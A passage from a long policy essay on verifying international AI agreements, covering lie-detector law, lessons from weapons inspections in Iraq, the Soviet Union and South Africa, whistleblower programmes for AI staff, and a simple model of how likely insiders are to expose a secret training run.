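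The public could not easily check how the project had assessed its own legality and ethics. Patrick Breyer, a member of the European Parliament, sued for the documents. An EU court ordered a partial release in 2021, and the EU's highest court rejected Breyer's appeal for more in 2023. Inspectors who used secret software under an AI agreement would invite similar disputes, but the challenger would be a suspicious government rather than a single politician.

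### Legal limits

In the United States, the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 generally bars private employers from using lie detectors on staff and job applicants. It doesn't apply to government employers. As the Department of Energy explains, the government can also test the staff of some defence and intelligence contractors, and of any contractor whose work involves top secret information.

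Most American AI engineers work for private companies, so their employers could not ordinarily make them take a lie detector test to reassure China. The government could test those who do top secret work for it, but this would leave out much of a typical laboratory's staff. To allow wider testing, Congress would probably have to write an exemption into the law implementing the treaty.

American courts rarely admit polygraph results, but federal agencies often use polygraphs in investigations, according to AM 590 The Answer's *Pentagon is the latest agency to announce a leak investigation*. Courts have also refused to admit MRI lie tests. In 2010 a federal court in Tennessee excluded one offered by Lorne Semrau, a psychologist accused of healthcare fraud. The test's real-world error rate was unknown, and a first scan had suggested that Semrau was lying about one of the charges, while a repeat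 scan suggested that he was telling the truth. An appeals court upheld the decision in 2012. A New York court also excluded an MRI test in 2010, ruling that jurors should judge for themselves whether a witness is credible.

Inspectors could still use a scan as a lead despite these rulings. But the rulings suggest that a state accused on the basis of a scan could reasonably dismiss that evidence, since the accuser's own courts might also reject it.

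The EU's AI Act allows police, immigration and border authorities to use AI "as polygraphs or similar tools", but classes these systems as high-risk. Developers will have to manage the risks, document how the systems work and make human oversight possible from 2 December 2027, a date set by a 2026 amendment that postponed these duties. Since 2 February 2025, the Act has also banned AI that infers people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. This ban probably covers an employer's lie detector that inferred fear from engineers' faces, but probably not one that analysed only transcripts, because the rule concerns biometric data such as faces and voices.

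The Act has a large gap for verification, because it exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A European government could argue that checking compliance with an AI treaty falls under national security. The Act also does not cover traditional polygraphs that use no AI.

### Pretexts and whistleblowers

Suppose a state wants an excuse to leave an AI agreement. If its inspectors give the polygraph test from the earlier examples to 1,000 of its rival's engineers, all of them honest, about 246 will fail. The state could then truthfully announce that about a quarter of the engineers tested had failed a lie-detector test. The rival would have no good way to answer this, whereas it could at least respond to an accusation about a suspicious building by letting inspectors in.

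The parties could adapt some protections from the Department of Energy's rule. They could agree that a failed test can lead only to a further check, never to a sanction, and that neither side will publish the results. They could also record every session and limit the questions to a short agreed list. But they could not copy the department's appeals procedure. The office that recommends what should happen to an employee and the officials who hear the appeal both belong to the department. Between rival states, this arrangement would let the accuser judge the case, so a neutral body would have to read the charts. Baker and colleagues suggest a possible compromise for interviews, in which a national verification office hires citizens of other countries to conduct them.

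The inspected state could use the same test to find out who has spoken to the inspectors. Suppose 20 people know about a hidden site and one of them has reported it. The state asks each of them whether they did. The polygraph works best on questions about a specific event, like this one, and the group is small. The test has an 80% chance of flagging the whistleblower and would also flag about 5 of the other 19.

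For inspectors, five false alarms for every correct one would be a serious problem, but a ruthless government could simply dismiss or imprison all six. The polygraph is therefore more useful for punishing whistleblowers than for verifying an agreement, because the people doing the punishing may not care about false alarms. Fear of the test could also keep the whistleblower quiet in the first place, even if it doesn't work. (How an agreement could protect whistleblowers is a separate question.)

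### Would a reliable lie detector be desirable?

Baker and colleagues refuse, in a single sentence, to recommend better lie detectors, and they leave the technology off their list of research priorities because they consider it too easy to abuse. They don't spell out the argument, but it is easy to reconstruct. A government with a reliable detector could ask every officer whether they were loyal and every official whether they had spoken to a journalist. It could also find conspirators before they acted, which would be welcome if they were terrorists but disastrous if they were trying to remove a dictator.

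The opposing case is that a reliable detector would remove a main cause of conflict between governments, which is that they cannot prove they are telling the truth. If leaders, officials and engineers on both sides could show that they knew of no secret training run, neither side would need to race for fear of one. Ralph Gerard's old proposal was similar but lacked a machine that worked. A reliable detector could also make verification less intrusive, because inspectors could ask a few questions instead of monitoring thousands of computers and their users.

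Reliable lie detectors would help many of the people harmed by current methods. Tillson could have proved their innocence without the reporter's help, and Deskovic might never have gone to prison. A whistleblower with no documents could show that they believed their own story. If reliable detectors were also cheap and widely available, voters could ask politicians to take a test, and refusing might become embarrassing.

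Making lie detectors widely available may not lead to equal use. However cheap the machine is, a minister can order a clerk to take a test, but not the other way around. The reported waivers at the FBI and the halt to the Pentagon's tests suggest that powerful people will find ways to exempt themselves and their allies. An agreement between two governments of similar strength is more promising, because each can insist on testing the other's officials. Even then, a perfect detector would not reveal a violation that leaders didn't know about, or show whether they would later change their minds.

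Refusing to fund the research may not stop it. Language models are getting better at detecting lies in written statements, at least in some experiments, and companies and intelligence agencies have their own reasons to improve lie detection. If reliable detectors are coming anyway, it may be better for several countries to develop them openly than for one to do so in secret. But this argument is weak while no method is close to reliable outside the laboratory, and public funding could bring the abuses sooner.

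Baker and colleagues' caution seems right for now. Governments can already use polygraphs to frighten staff, even though the machines don't work very well, while nearly all the benefits for trust require better technology. Two governments could agree to use a future detector only for a few questions about AI, but each could still use it on its own citizens after the inspectors left.

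## What arms inspectors have learned from people

Weapons inspectors have questioned scientists and officials for decades without lie detectors. Their record is probably the best guide to how interviews would work under an AI agreement, because the people they questioned had far more at stake than volunteers in an experiment, and their governments often told them what to say.

### Cover stories in Iraq

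After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and its longer-range missiles. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspected the nuclear programme, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), inspected the rest. Iraq agreed in May 1991 that inspectors could interview people, enter any site and copy any record, according to UNMOVIC's *Summary of the compendium of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes* (2006). (UNMOVIC was the body that replaced UNSCOM in 1999.)

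Inspectors in Iraq had the right to ask questions but did not get honest answers. Iraq declared in 1991 that its biological weapons work had been limited to research at one site. Before the inspectors arrived, Iraqis had cleaned the production sites, removed the records and prepared cover stories. They described Al Hakam, their main biological weapons factory, as a plant for products such as vaccines. Inspectors visited it in each of the next four years and noticed the bunkers and air defences, but found no proof that it made weapons. They also visited a livestock vaccine factory and judged it legitimate, although it had produced a biological weapon too.

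UNSCOM learned from import records that Iraq had bought large quantities of growth media, the nutrients used to grow bacteria. Iraq could not explain the purchases, and under pressure over them it finally admitted in July 1995 that it had lied and had produced biological weapons at Al Hakam, as UNMOVIC's *Examples of lessons learned in the course of the work* (2005) recounts.

Interviews were more useful when inspectors combined them with other evidence. Iraq at first admitted only to laboratory research on the nerve agent VX, but declared in 1996 that it had made 3.9 tonnes. Purchase records had shown that Iraq bought large amounts of the ingredients, and former suppliers helped confirm this. Interviews with Iraqi scientists exposed gaps in the official account, and defectors described efforts to put VX into weapons. These interviews mainly helped inspectors decide where to look next. Chemists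 later found traces of VX on equipment.

Witnesses who agreed with each other could still be wrong. Until August 1997, Iraq coached its staff to support a false account of when it had destroyed its missile launchers.

The inspectors also made mistakes. UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned* reports that many asked vague questions, hoping to elicit something revealing, which rarely worked. When interviewers compared notes, they found they had understood the same answers very differently, and some of the recordings were too unintelligible to settle the disagreements. A second translator often read a document differently from the first, and an interpreter's mistake could become an accepted fact. UNMOVIC warns against treating an imprecise answer in an interview like sworn testimony.

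### Hussein Kamel's defection

In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the head of Iraq's weapons industries, fled to Jordan. Iraq feared what he would reveal, so it blamed him for the earlier deception and directed inspectors to a chicken farm, where they found crates containing about half a million pages of weapons documents. It also admitted that it had made biological weapons at two more sites and loaded them into bombs and missile warheads.

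People often credit Kamel with exposing the biological programme, but Iraq had admitted to production a month before he defected. The Iraqi government also supplied the most important new evidence, in documents it handed over two days before UNSCOM's chairman, Rolf Ekéus, interviewed Kamel in Amman. A defector can therefore prompt disclosures before saying anything, if the government doesn't know how much the defector will tell.

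In the interview, Kamel said that Iraq had destroyed all its banned weapons after the war, on his orders. This was largely true, but hard to believe from someone who had spent years helping to deceive inspectors. In 2002 and 2003, American officials cited the defection as proof that Iraq could fool inspectors, without mentioning his claim about the weapons, which became public only weeks before the invasion.

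Kamel returned to Iraq in February 1996 after being promised a pardon, and gunmen killed him within days. Any Iraqi scientist thinking of talking to inspectors would have known this.

### Minders and interviews abroad

Inspectors left Iraq in 1998 and returned in November 2002 with stronger powers. Security Council Resolution 1441 let them interview anyone in private, inside or outside Iraq, and help the person's family leave too. In theory, this solved the problem of the "minders", the Iraqi officials who sat in on interviews and could report what people said.

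In practice, almost nobody accepted a private interview. By late January 2003 UNMOVIC had asked 11 people, and all had insisted on having an official present or on meeting at Iraq's monitoring directorate, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Briefed by Chief UN Weapons Experts on First 60 Days* (2003). The IAEA's first three requests also failed. UNMOVIC had soon asked 13 people without getting a single private interview, according to UN News' *Planned interview with Iraqi cancelled as inspections continue, UN says*. One senior scientist came alone but refused to talk on UNMOVIC's terms (UN News' *As Security Council hears update of Iraq arms probe, UN monitors continue*).

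Iraq had reportedly discouraged its scientists from talking in private but relented by mid-February, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iraq*. By 7 March, UNMOVIC had asked 38 people for private interviews, and 10 had accepted its terms. UNMOVIC's chairman, Hans Blix, still doubted that anyone in Iraq could speak free of pressure. No interviews took place abroad before the invasion began on 20 March. A scientist could take a spouse and children out of the country but would probably have had to leave some relatives behind, and an invitation to leave would have marked the scientist as a possible informer.

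At the time, the refusals looked like evidence of guilt. After the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group relied heavily on interviews with former officials and found no stockpiles of banned weapons, so most of the scientists who refused had no hidden weapons to protect. A refusal is evidence of cheating only if scientists refuse more often when their government is cheating. Suppose 95% would refuse if it were cheating and 90% if it were not. Each refusal then multiplies the odds of cheating by less than 1.06. Thirteen refusals would double the odds if the scientists decided independently, but they were all afraid of the same government, so the refusals together were little stronger evidence than a single one.

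Fear also kept people from revealing facts that would have helped Iraq. In January 2003 Blix listed Iraq's anthrax among the main unresolved questions, because Iraq could not prove that it had destroyed the stock in 1991. Iraqi scientists told the Iraq Survey Group in 2004 that they had disposed of biological agent at an undeclared site near one of Saddam's palaces and had been afraid to admit it.

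The inspectors had more success with ordinary conversations at work. The IAEA interviewed many scientists, managers and technicians during unannounced visits and found this valuable. The United States suspected that Iraq wanted aluminium tubes for enriching uranium, but Iraq said they were for conventional rockets. Inspectors questioned the staff involved, visited the rocket factory, took samples of the tubes and read the purchase contracts. They provisionally concluded that the tubes fitted Iraq's explanation, and the Iraq Survey Group later agreed.

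Inspectors also had trouble finding the right people to question. Iraq named about 400 people who had worked on its biological, chemical and missile programmes, and added about 80 after complaints. UNSCOM had interviewed or learned of more than 3,500 such people. The longer list covered only about 14% of that number, and Iraq had chosen who was on it.

### Curveball

Inspectors in Baghdad struggled to get anyone to talk, but German intelligence already had an Iraqi source who talked freely. Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, a chemical engineer, arrived in Germany in 1999 and applied for asylum. He said that Iraq made biological weapons in laboratories mounted on lorries. The Germans codenamed him Curveball and questioned him for more than a year, and the Americans turned the results into almost a hundred reports.

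In 2005, an American presidential commission on intelligence failures found that nearly all the evidence for the mobile laboratories came from Curveball. The Germans had not let the Americans question him, though one American official met him in 2000 and came away with doubts. On 5 February 2003, the US Secretary of State, Colin Powell, nevertheless presented the laboratories to the Security Council as fact and said that four sources had described them. American military intelligence had labelled one of the other three a fabricator nine months earlier, but nobody had withdrawn that source's report.

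Three days after Powell's speech, UN inspectors searched the site where Curveball claimed to have worked. A wall blocked the route the lorries were supposed to take, and samples showed no trace of biological weapons. The United States invaded the following month. Curveball admitted in 2011 that he had made the story up and said he had wanted to bring down Saddam's government.

Better interviewing might have exposed Curveball sooner, but the main failure was that nobody checked his story at the site for three years. Inspectors then checked it in a single visit, but the governments preparing for war would not change their minds. UNMOVIC also investigated other defectors' claims about secret biological weapons plants and found them groundless.

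### A secret that thousands kept

The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and then greatly expanded its programme. Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise, employed around 30,000 people at its height, according to its former deputy head, Ken Alibek. Many of them knew only a cover story about vaccines or defence.

In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. When Soviet doctors visited the United States in 1988, American scientists questioned them at length. The doctors were well informed and consistent, and several respected experts found the meat explanation plausible, although it was wrong.

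The secret began to come out in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described a huge programme that included work on plague. British and American experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991. Their hosts had prepared for the visits, but at the Vector institute in Siberia a junior employee told the British inspector David Kelly that the staff worked with smallpox. Only two laboratories, in Atlanta and Moscow, had permission to hold the virus. Vector's managers denied the remark. Alibek, who had helped stage the visits, moved to the United States in 1992 and confirmed much of Pasechnik's account. President Boris Yeltsin admitted that year that the programme had existed.

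Interviews also helped settle what had happened in Sverdlovsk. Once Russia allowed it, an American team visited the city in 1992 and 1993 and asked the victims' families where each victim had been in early April 1979. Most had been in a narrow strip of the city that ran downwind from the military site on one day. The families knew nothing about biological weapons, but the team could compare their answers with weather records, which nobody had thought to falsify. Local pathologists had also secretly kept tissue samples that showed the victims had inhaled the anthrax.

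These events give little reason to expect large secrets to leak by themselves. News of Germany's secret rearmament in the 1920s did leak, but no government was willing to act on it. The Treaty of Versailles banned German tanks and military aircraft, so the army trained its tank crews and pilots in the Soviet Union. *Inspection for Disarmament* (Melman, 1958), which considered whether a country's own people could help to inspect it, included a chapter on this episode. In December 1926 the *Manchester Guardian* reported on the military cooperation, and the German politician Philipp Scheidemann denounced it in parliament. The Allied inspectors still left Germany the next month, because their governments wanted better relations. A German court later imprisoned the editor Carl von Ossietzky for publishing an article about the secret air force.

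### South Africa's dismantled bombs

South Africa built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them around 1990. It joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, but for almost two years it let IAEA inspectors check its uranium without telling them about the bombs. In March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk revealed the programme and invited the IAEA to examine it.

The inspectors could then question people who had run the programme, and the South African government wanted them to answer. The staff explained how many bombs they had built, how they had taken them apart and where the uranium had gone. The inspectors compared these accounts with the surviving production records, measured the uranium, and visited the workshops and two shafts that South Africa had drilled for nuclear tests in the Kalahari Desert. They found no sign that anything was missing. In *Hans Blix, Chief U.N. weapons inspections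 report on Iraq*, Blix (2003) told the Security Council that South Africa had welcomed inspection as a way to build confidence, whereas Iraq had not genuinely accepted the demand to disarm.

Besides cooperation, the two cases differed in what inspectors could measure. Both countries had destroyed weapons and documents without supervision, which is why Iraq could never prove its case. But inspectors in South Africa could measure the uranium and compare it with the production records, while nobody could measure the anthrax that Iraqi scientists had poured into the ground. A forbidden AI model is more like the anthrax, because even if a laboratory honestly deleted it, the staff would find it hard to prove that nobody had kept a copy.

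### When the answers were reliable

These cases suggest that interviews work best when the state has decided to cooperate and inspectors can check the answers against documents and sites. We test this idea in the table.

| Who spoke | Had the state decided to cooperate? | What could people check at the time? | Was the account true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraqi officials on biological weapons, 1991–95 | No | Import records, from about 1995 | No, until the records forced an admission |
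| Hussein Kamel, 1995 | No, but he had left | Documents that Iraq handed over | Largely |
| Curveball, 2000–01 | No, but he had left | Very little until inspectors returned | No |
| Soviet doctors on Sverdlovsk, 1988 | No | Very little | No |
| Vladimir Pasechnik, 1989 | No, but he had left | Soviet sites, from 1991 | Largely |
| Families in Sverdlovsk, 1992–93 | Partly | Weather records and tissue samples | Yes |
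| South African staff, 1993 | Yes | Uranium, records and sites | Yes, as far as anyone knows |

The cases broadly fit, but cooperation was not essential. Kamel, Pasechnik and the Vector employee all told the truth against their governments' wishes. Leaving the country protected people from their government but also gave them reasons to exaggerate, since a dramatic story could help them get asylum or start a war. Without physical evidence, an interviewer in 2000 would have had trouble telling Curveball from a truthful defector like Pasechnik.

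Checks also prompted admissions, as well as catching lies. The import records led Iraq to tell the truth in July 1995, much as well-timed evidence can lead a suspect to change their story in a police interview.

The pattern is not fully reliable, because these are famous cases and the table omits violations that nobody discovered. Cooperation is also much easier to recognise afterwards. Iraq seemed uncooperative in early 2003 but had few banned weapons left to hide. In 1992, South Africa was still concealing its past, although it seemed cooperative. Inspectors of an AI agreement would have to judge a government's intentions before they knew the outcome.

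### Proposals for AI interviews

Three recent reports recommend interviews to help verify AI agreements. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, want inspectors to interview AI staff in neutral places and guarantee their safety. They think states could arrange this in less than a year. Baker and colleagues would limit questions to a narrow scope agreed in advance, so that engineers don't have to reveal trade secrets. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, propose semi-structured interviews, in which inspectors prepare topics but can follow up on the answers. They also suggest regular in-person meetings, in case a government blocks other ways of contacting inspectors.

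Iraq shows why inspectors need to offer both a neutral place to talk and a guarantee of safety. UNMOVIC could offer a scientist an interview in a hotel room without a minder, but the scientist still had to go home afterwards. Resolution 1441 allowed inspectors to take families abroad, but it could not protect relatives who stayed behind. The South African staff needed neither condition, because their government wanted them to talk. Inspectors most need these conditions where the government does not want its staff to talk, and those governments are the least likely to grant them.

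An AI agreement could reduce the danger by making the interviews routine. If every senior engineer spent two days a year with inspectors in a third country, the trip would not mark anyone as an informer. The inspected state could still threaten the engineers' families, but it would not know which engineer had talked. The two governments would have to agree to this before any suspicion arose, because a later request would look like an accusation.

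Narrow questions would have helped UNSCOM, whose inspectors often asked vague ones. But a fixed list of questions would let a state rehearse every answer, and a question about anthrax would not have revealed the smallpox at Vector. A reasonable compromise would be to agree on the subjects, such as large training runs and the sites where they take place, and let inspectors ask any follow-up questions about them.

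Interviews don't help if inspectors question the wrong people. Wasil and colleagues point out that a state could move forbidden work to an organisation not registered as an AI developer. Iraq did something similar when it made biological weapons at a livestock vaccine plant. Inspectors could check the state's staff list by consulting research publications and former employees.

### Why national intelligence matters

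Pasechnik went to the British government. There was no international inspectorate for biological weapons. The tip about Iraq's growth media also came from a government. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies. In 1993, for example, the IAEA showed its board American satellite photographs of suspected nuclear waste sites in North Korea.

National agencies have decades of experience with secret sources, and they can give a defector a new home and a new identity. An international agency could in theory build its own spy network, but its members would be reluctant to create another organisation that might spy on them. Baker and colleagues, who include national intelligence among their six layers of verification, suggest that smaller countries could rely on the great powers to watch each other, since the United States and China would each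 have every reason to look for the other's violations.

The same rivalry makes the results hard to trust. A government can exaggerate what it knows, as the United States did with Curveball, and it will seldom let others question its source. Intelligence also goes out of date, and a defector's information could take weeks or months to reach UN inspectors. UNMOVIC concluded that inspections inside Iraq produced more timely and accurate information than outside sources did.

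Close ties with intelligence agencies can also discredit inspectors. Governments lent UNSCOM most of its staff, and in 1999 the press reported that the United States had used the inspections to spy on Iraq, which badly damaged UNSCOM's reputation. UNMOVIC hired its own staff and accepted intelligence from governments but gave none in return. This protected its independence, though it may have received fewer tips because the agencies never learned whether their information was any good.

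Inspectors of an AI agreement could accept tips on similar terms if each one includes something they can check, such as a building, a date or a shipment of chips. The agency could then keep its source secret without making the inspected state answer an accusation based only on an anonymous person's word. Governments would also have to accept the result when inspectors check a tip and find nothing.

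## Whistleblowers and the number of people a violation needs

A tip about a hidden data centre can also come from someone who works there. Inspectors use interviews and lie-detector tests to get information from people who are hiding it, whereas a whistleblower volunteers it. If one of 20 insiders reports a secret training run, it no longer matters how well the other 19 can lie. The report may be false, but if it names a building, inspectors can go and look, which is easier than judging whether an engineer's denial is sincere.

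In 1971, Portnoy listed four requirements for voluntary reporting. Someone has to know about the violation, be willing to report it, and have a safe way to reach the inspectors, and the inspectors have to be able to confirm the report. Any of these requirements can go unmet. For example, a technician may install servers without knowing they are undeclared, or an engineer may know about the violation but say nothing out of loyalty.

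### Inspection by the people

In the late 1950s Lewis Bohn, who also proposed knowledge detection, and the industrial engineer Seymour Melman independently suggested asking ordinary citizens to report violations of arms agreements. Melman called this "inspection by the people". He reasoned that building a few hundred ballistic missiles in secret would take many thousands of workers, and that one defector could expose the effort. Reporting would be every citizen's duty. Inspectors would get radio time and newspaper space to describe suspicious work, such as machining parts to unusually fine tolerances.

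To keep the channel open, inspectors would constantly post test letters to their own office from all over the country. If letters disappeared or showed signs of tampering, the inspectors would know that someone was interfering. Bohn suggested telephone offices for anonymous calls, and the physicist Leo Szilard wanted offices where informants could walk in with their families and receive asylum. Portnoy and Melman preferred the post.

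Melman's project also commissioned a poll in six countries. The share of people who said they would report secret weapons-making ranged from 50% in Britain to 83% in Japan. But the question was about "someone" in the country making weapons, and Portnoy points out that many people may not have pictured their own government. Melman didn't expect everyone who said they would report violations to do so, but thought that even half of them would be plenty. The poll didn't include the Soviet Union, where Melman doubted that the scheme would work.

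Portnoy also worried that inspectors would be overwhelmed by false reports, either from honestly mistaken people or from a government trying to hide a real violation among them. The European Commission on Human Rights, which accepted complaints from individuals, had received more than 4,600 since 1953 and rejected about 95% without asking the accused government to comment. Portnoy proposed a similar filter for arms control. A rival power would compare each report with its own intelligence and drop most of them, and the accused government would have to explain the rest. Even with this filter, Portnoy wanted to use public reporting only as a supplement at first. Inspectors of an AI agreement would need a better filter, because a government could now use a language model to write thousands of plausible reports.

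### A programme for AI staff

Baker and colleagues propose a programme for the staff of AI developers and their suppliers instead of the whole population. It would work roughly as follows:

1. The inspected state lists the relevant employees. Inspectors check the list, for instance by testing whether each person knows what someone in their job should know.
2. The state regularly sends these employees to a building near their offices that the inspectors have secured. Every visit lasts equally long, so that a whistleblower's visit doesn't stand out.
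3. Each employee reads the parts of their employer's declarations that concern their own work. A representative of each side supervises, but neither can see the screen.
4. The inspectors take a cryptographic hash of the files, a short code that changes if anyone alters them. This shows whether the employee saw the same declarations that the state gave the inspectors.
5. In private, an inspector asks whether the declarations are accurate. The employee can describe a violation and say where to look, but can't hand over models, data or code.
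6. If the inspectors confirm the report by other means, the employee can receive a reward and perhaps asylum.

The third step lets an employee expose a violation without knowing there is one. For example, an engineer whose team used 8,000 chips in March might notice that the declaration lists only 5,000. Visits also avoid the weaknesses of online reporting, where encryption does little to protect someone whose computer the state has already compromised or who types in front of a security camera.

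Inspectors could not practically visit everyone at the largest suppliers. The chip manufacturer TSMC and Amazon's cloud computing business each have about 100,000 employees, so inspectors would have to concentrate on the most relevant ones. Some specialist groups are small enough to cover almost completely. A state would probably need hardware security researchers to defeat the security features of AI chips. One academic told Baker and colleagues that the United States has only 100 to 200 such researchers, including graduate students.

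Whistleblowers could be particularly useful for finding hidden data centres. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that hiding a site with the computing power of 100,000 H100 chips would be difficult, but that inspectors could not rule one out with full confidence. It suggests whistleblower programmes to help reduce the remaining doubt. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) recommends secure and anonymous channels for reporting secret projects. It also suggests that world leaders publicly declare that joining such a project is a serious offence, even on a superior's orders. This could make staff more willing to report, because they could see themselves as following their leaders' stated policy.

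### The chance that somebody talks

A simple model shows how the chance of a report depends on the number of insiders. Suppose that each insider has the same small chance *p* per year of exposing the violation, and that insiders act independently. Over *t* years, *k* insiders will produce *pkt* reports on average, and the chance of at least one is

1 − exp(−*pkt*)

The result depends heavily on *p*. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) gives the best-known estimate, about 4 in a million, or 0.0004%, for large conspiracies. The table shows the chance of a report within two years at this rate and some higher ones.

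| Rate per insider per year | 20 insiders | 100 insiders | 300 insiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0004% (Grimes's main estimate) | 0.02% | 0.08% | 0.2% |
| 0.025% (Grimes's highest estimate) | 1% | 5% | 14% |
| 0.1% | 4% | 18% | 45% |
| 1% | 33% | 86% | 99.8% |

At Grimes's main estimate, a state could tell 300 people about a secret training run with almost no risk of a leak. At a rate of 1%, the secret would almost certainly come out. The opinion poll implies much higher rates still. If each of 20 insiders really had a 50% chance of reporting the violation, the chance that all stayed silent would be about one in a million.

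(Grimes's own formula replaces *pk* with 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. The two agree when *pk* is small. For 300 insiders at 1%, Grimes's version gives 85%, because it never allows more than one expected leak a year, however many people know.)

For an agreement, *p* has to combine several of Portnoy's requirements. Suppose that 2% of insiders try to report each year, that half of these attempts reach the inspectors, and that half of those contain something the inspectors can confirm. Then *p* is 0.5% per year. Over two years, the chance of at least one usable report would be 95% with 300 insiders and 18% with 20.

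A report is much less useful if it arrives after the state has the finished model, and a large training run may take only a few months. If each of 300 insiders has a 1% chance per year of reporting the violation, the chance of at least one report within three months is 53%.

Insiders' decisions may also be linked. A state that is good at selecting loyal people will have many of them, and all its insiders will respond to the same threats. Suppose *p* is equally likely to be 2% or 0.01%, depending on how well the state has selected its staff. The average is still about 1%, but the chance that 300 insiders expose the violation within two years falls from over 99% to 53%.

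### Why the rate is unknown

Grimes estimated *p* from three American scandals: the National Security Agency's (NSA) internet surveillance, which Edward Snowden revealed in 2013; the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors withheld treatment from Black men with syphilis; and misleading forensic work at the FBI. The NSA case gives the lowest estimate. Grimes assumed that 30,000 people had kept the secret for six years, and that by then the chance of exposure had reached at least one half. This makes *p* at least 4.09 in a million. The same calculation for the FBI, with 500 people and six years, gives a figure 60 times higher.

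The 30,000 people were the NSA's entire staff. Grimes deliberately used the largest possible number to be generous to the conspirators, and acknowledged that far fewer people probably knew. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, calls the headcounts guesswork and suggests the true number could have been in the hundreds or even the tens. If it was 100, *p* would be about 0.12%, and 300 insiders would have a 50% chance of exposing a violation within two years, instead of 0.2%.

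The estimate is also biased in the other direction. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that Grimes used only conspiracies that came to light. Hagen also finds the three cases too different to combine. The Tuskegee doctors published their results in medical journals, for example, while Snowden took extraordinary personal risks. Hagen also discusses an objection from the philosopher M Dentith, that the people who exposed the three scandals had not taken part in them. This objection matters less for inspectors, who would welcome reports from anyone who knew about a violation.

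Robbins also found a mathematical error. When members of a conspiracy die off, Grimes's curves show a fall in the probability that the conspiracy has already been exposed, which is impossible. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) avoids this error by using a formula that adds up the risk over time, but it keeps the same estimate of *p*. The error makes no difference when the number of insiders stays constant, as it does in the table.

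The Soviet biological weapons programme is a closer comparison for an AI agreement. Grimes's method gives a rate of about 1.5 in a million when applied to the programme's 30,000 staff and the 15 or so years before Pasechnik defected. But many of the staff knew only the cover story, and they had no inspectors to go to, no promise of asylum and no reward. A whistleblower programme would aim to change those conditions, so the historical rate can't show how well it would work.

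### What employees do about fraud

Corporate fraud provides better data on what makes people report. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They read about 800 news articles per case to find out who first exposed it. Employees exposed 17% of the cases, more than auditors (10%) or the main financial regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (7%). Employees have an advantage because they learn about fraud through their normal work, while outsiders have to search for it.

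Rewards seem to make a large difference to whether employees expose fraud. Under an American law against defrauding the government, a whistleblower can receive 15% to 30% of the money recovered. The law often applies in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the healthcare frauds but only 14% of the others, and the gap remained after Dyck and colleagues allowed for other differences between industries. Successful whistleblowers under this law received $46.7 million on average.

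Among employee whistleblowers whose names became public, 82% said they had lost their job, resigned under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. Congress passed a law in 2002 that included protection for whistleblowers, but Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that the protection had any effect. This suggests that a treaty should do more than forbid retaliation.

Smaller frauds show a similar pattern. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases in 143 countries and territories. Tips uncovered 43% of them, and more than half of the tips came from employees, according to Folsom Local News' *84% of fraudsters show at least one behavioral red flag* (2026). But in most of these cases the employer was the victim and had good reason to welcome the tip, whereas under an AI agreement the employer or the government would be the offender.

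All these percentages cover only discovered frauds. They show who exposed those frauds, but can't show how often employees know about a fraud and say nothing, which inspectors would need to know to estimate *p*.

In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) studied the motives of 30 whistleblowers chosen at random from public lists of notable cases. At least 87% appeared to have moral reasons, and 27% were motivated partly by money, although rewards were rarely available. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation, and four of the 30 received death threats. These were famous and successful whistleblowers, so the sample largely excludes people who gave up or stayed anonymous.

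Half of the 30 whistleblowers first reported the problem inside their own organisation. This is often sensible in a company, but in a secret state project it would tell the people in charge whom to watch. Staff would need to know in advance to go to the inspectors first. Between 20% and 33% of the whistleblowers had taken part in the wrongdoing themselves, so an agreement should probably also offer immunity to engineers who report a run they worked on.

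Beri and Baker recommend rewards of 10% to 30% of the resulting fine, which some American regulators already pay. A treaty violation may not lead to a fine, so the parties would have to set aside money for rewards in advance. Baker and colleagues suggest paying only for reports that inspectors independently confirm. Otherwise, a large reward would attract fabricated reports.

### Smaller teams

The argument that somebody will talk was fairly strong for the AI models of a few years ago. Baker and colleagues counted the people whom developers credited in their technical papers:

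| Model | Core contributors | All contributors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI, 2023) | 85 | 287 |
| Llama 3 (Meta, 2024) | 222 | 529 |
| Gemini (Google DeepMind, 2023) | 712 | 1,254 |

The developers defined contributors differently, and the lists probably leave out many people who built and maintained the data centres. The GPT-4 list omits Microsoft's staff, who helped with the computing. On the other hand, a secret project would have a reason to keep its team small, unlike a company that credits everyone who helped, and it could divide the work so that most of the staff knew only their own part.

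AI systems now do much of the work that these people did. According to Infobae, Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that its model Claude had written more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work.

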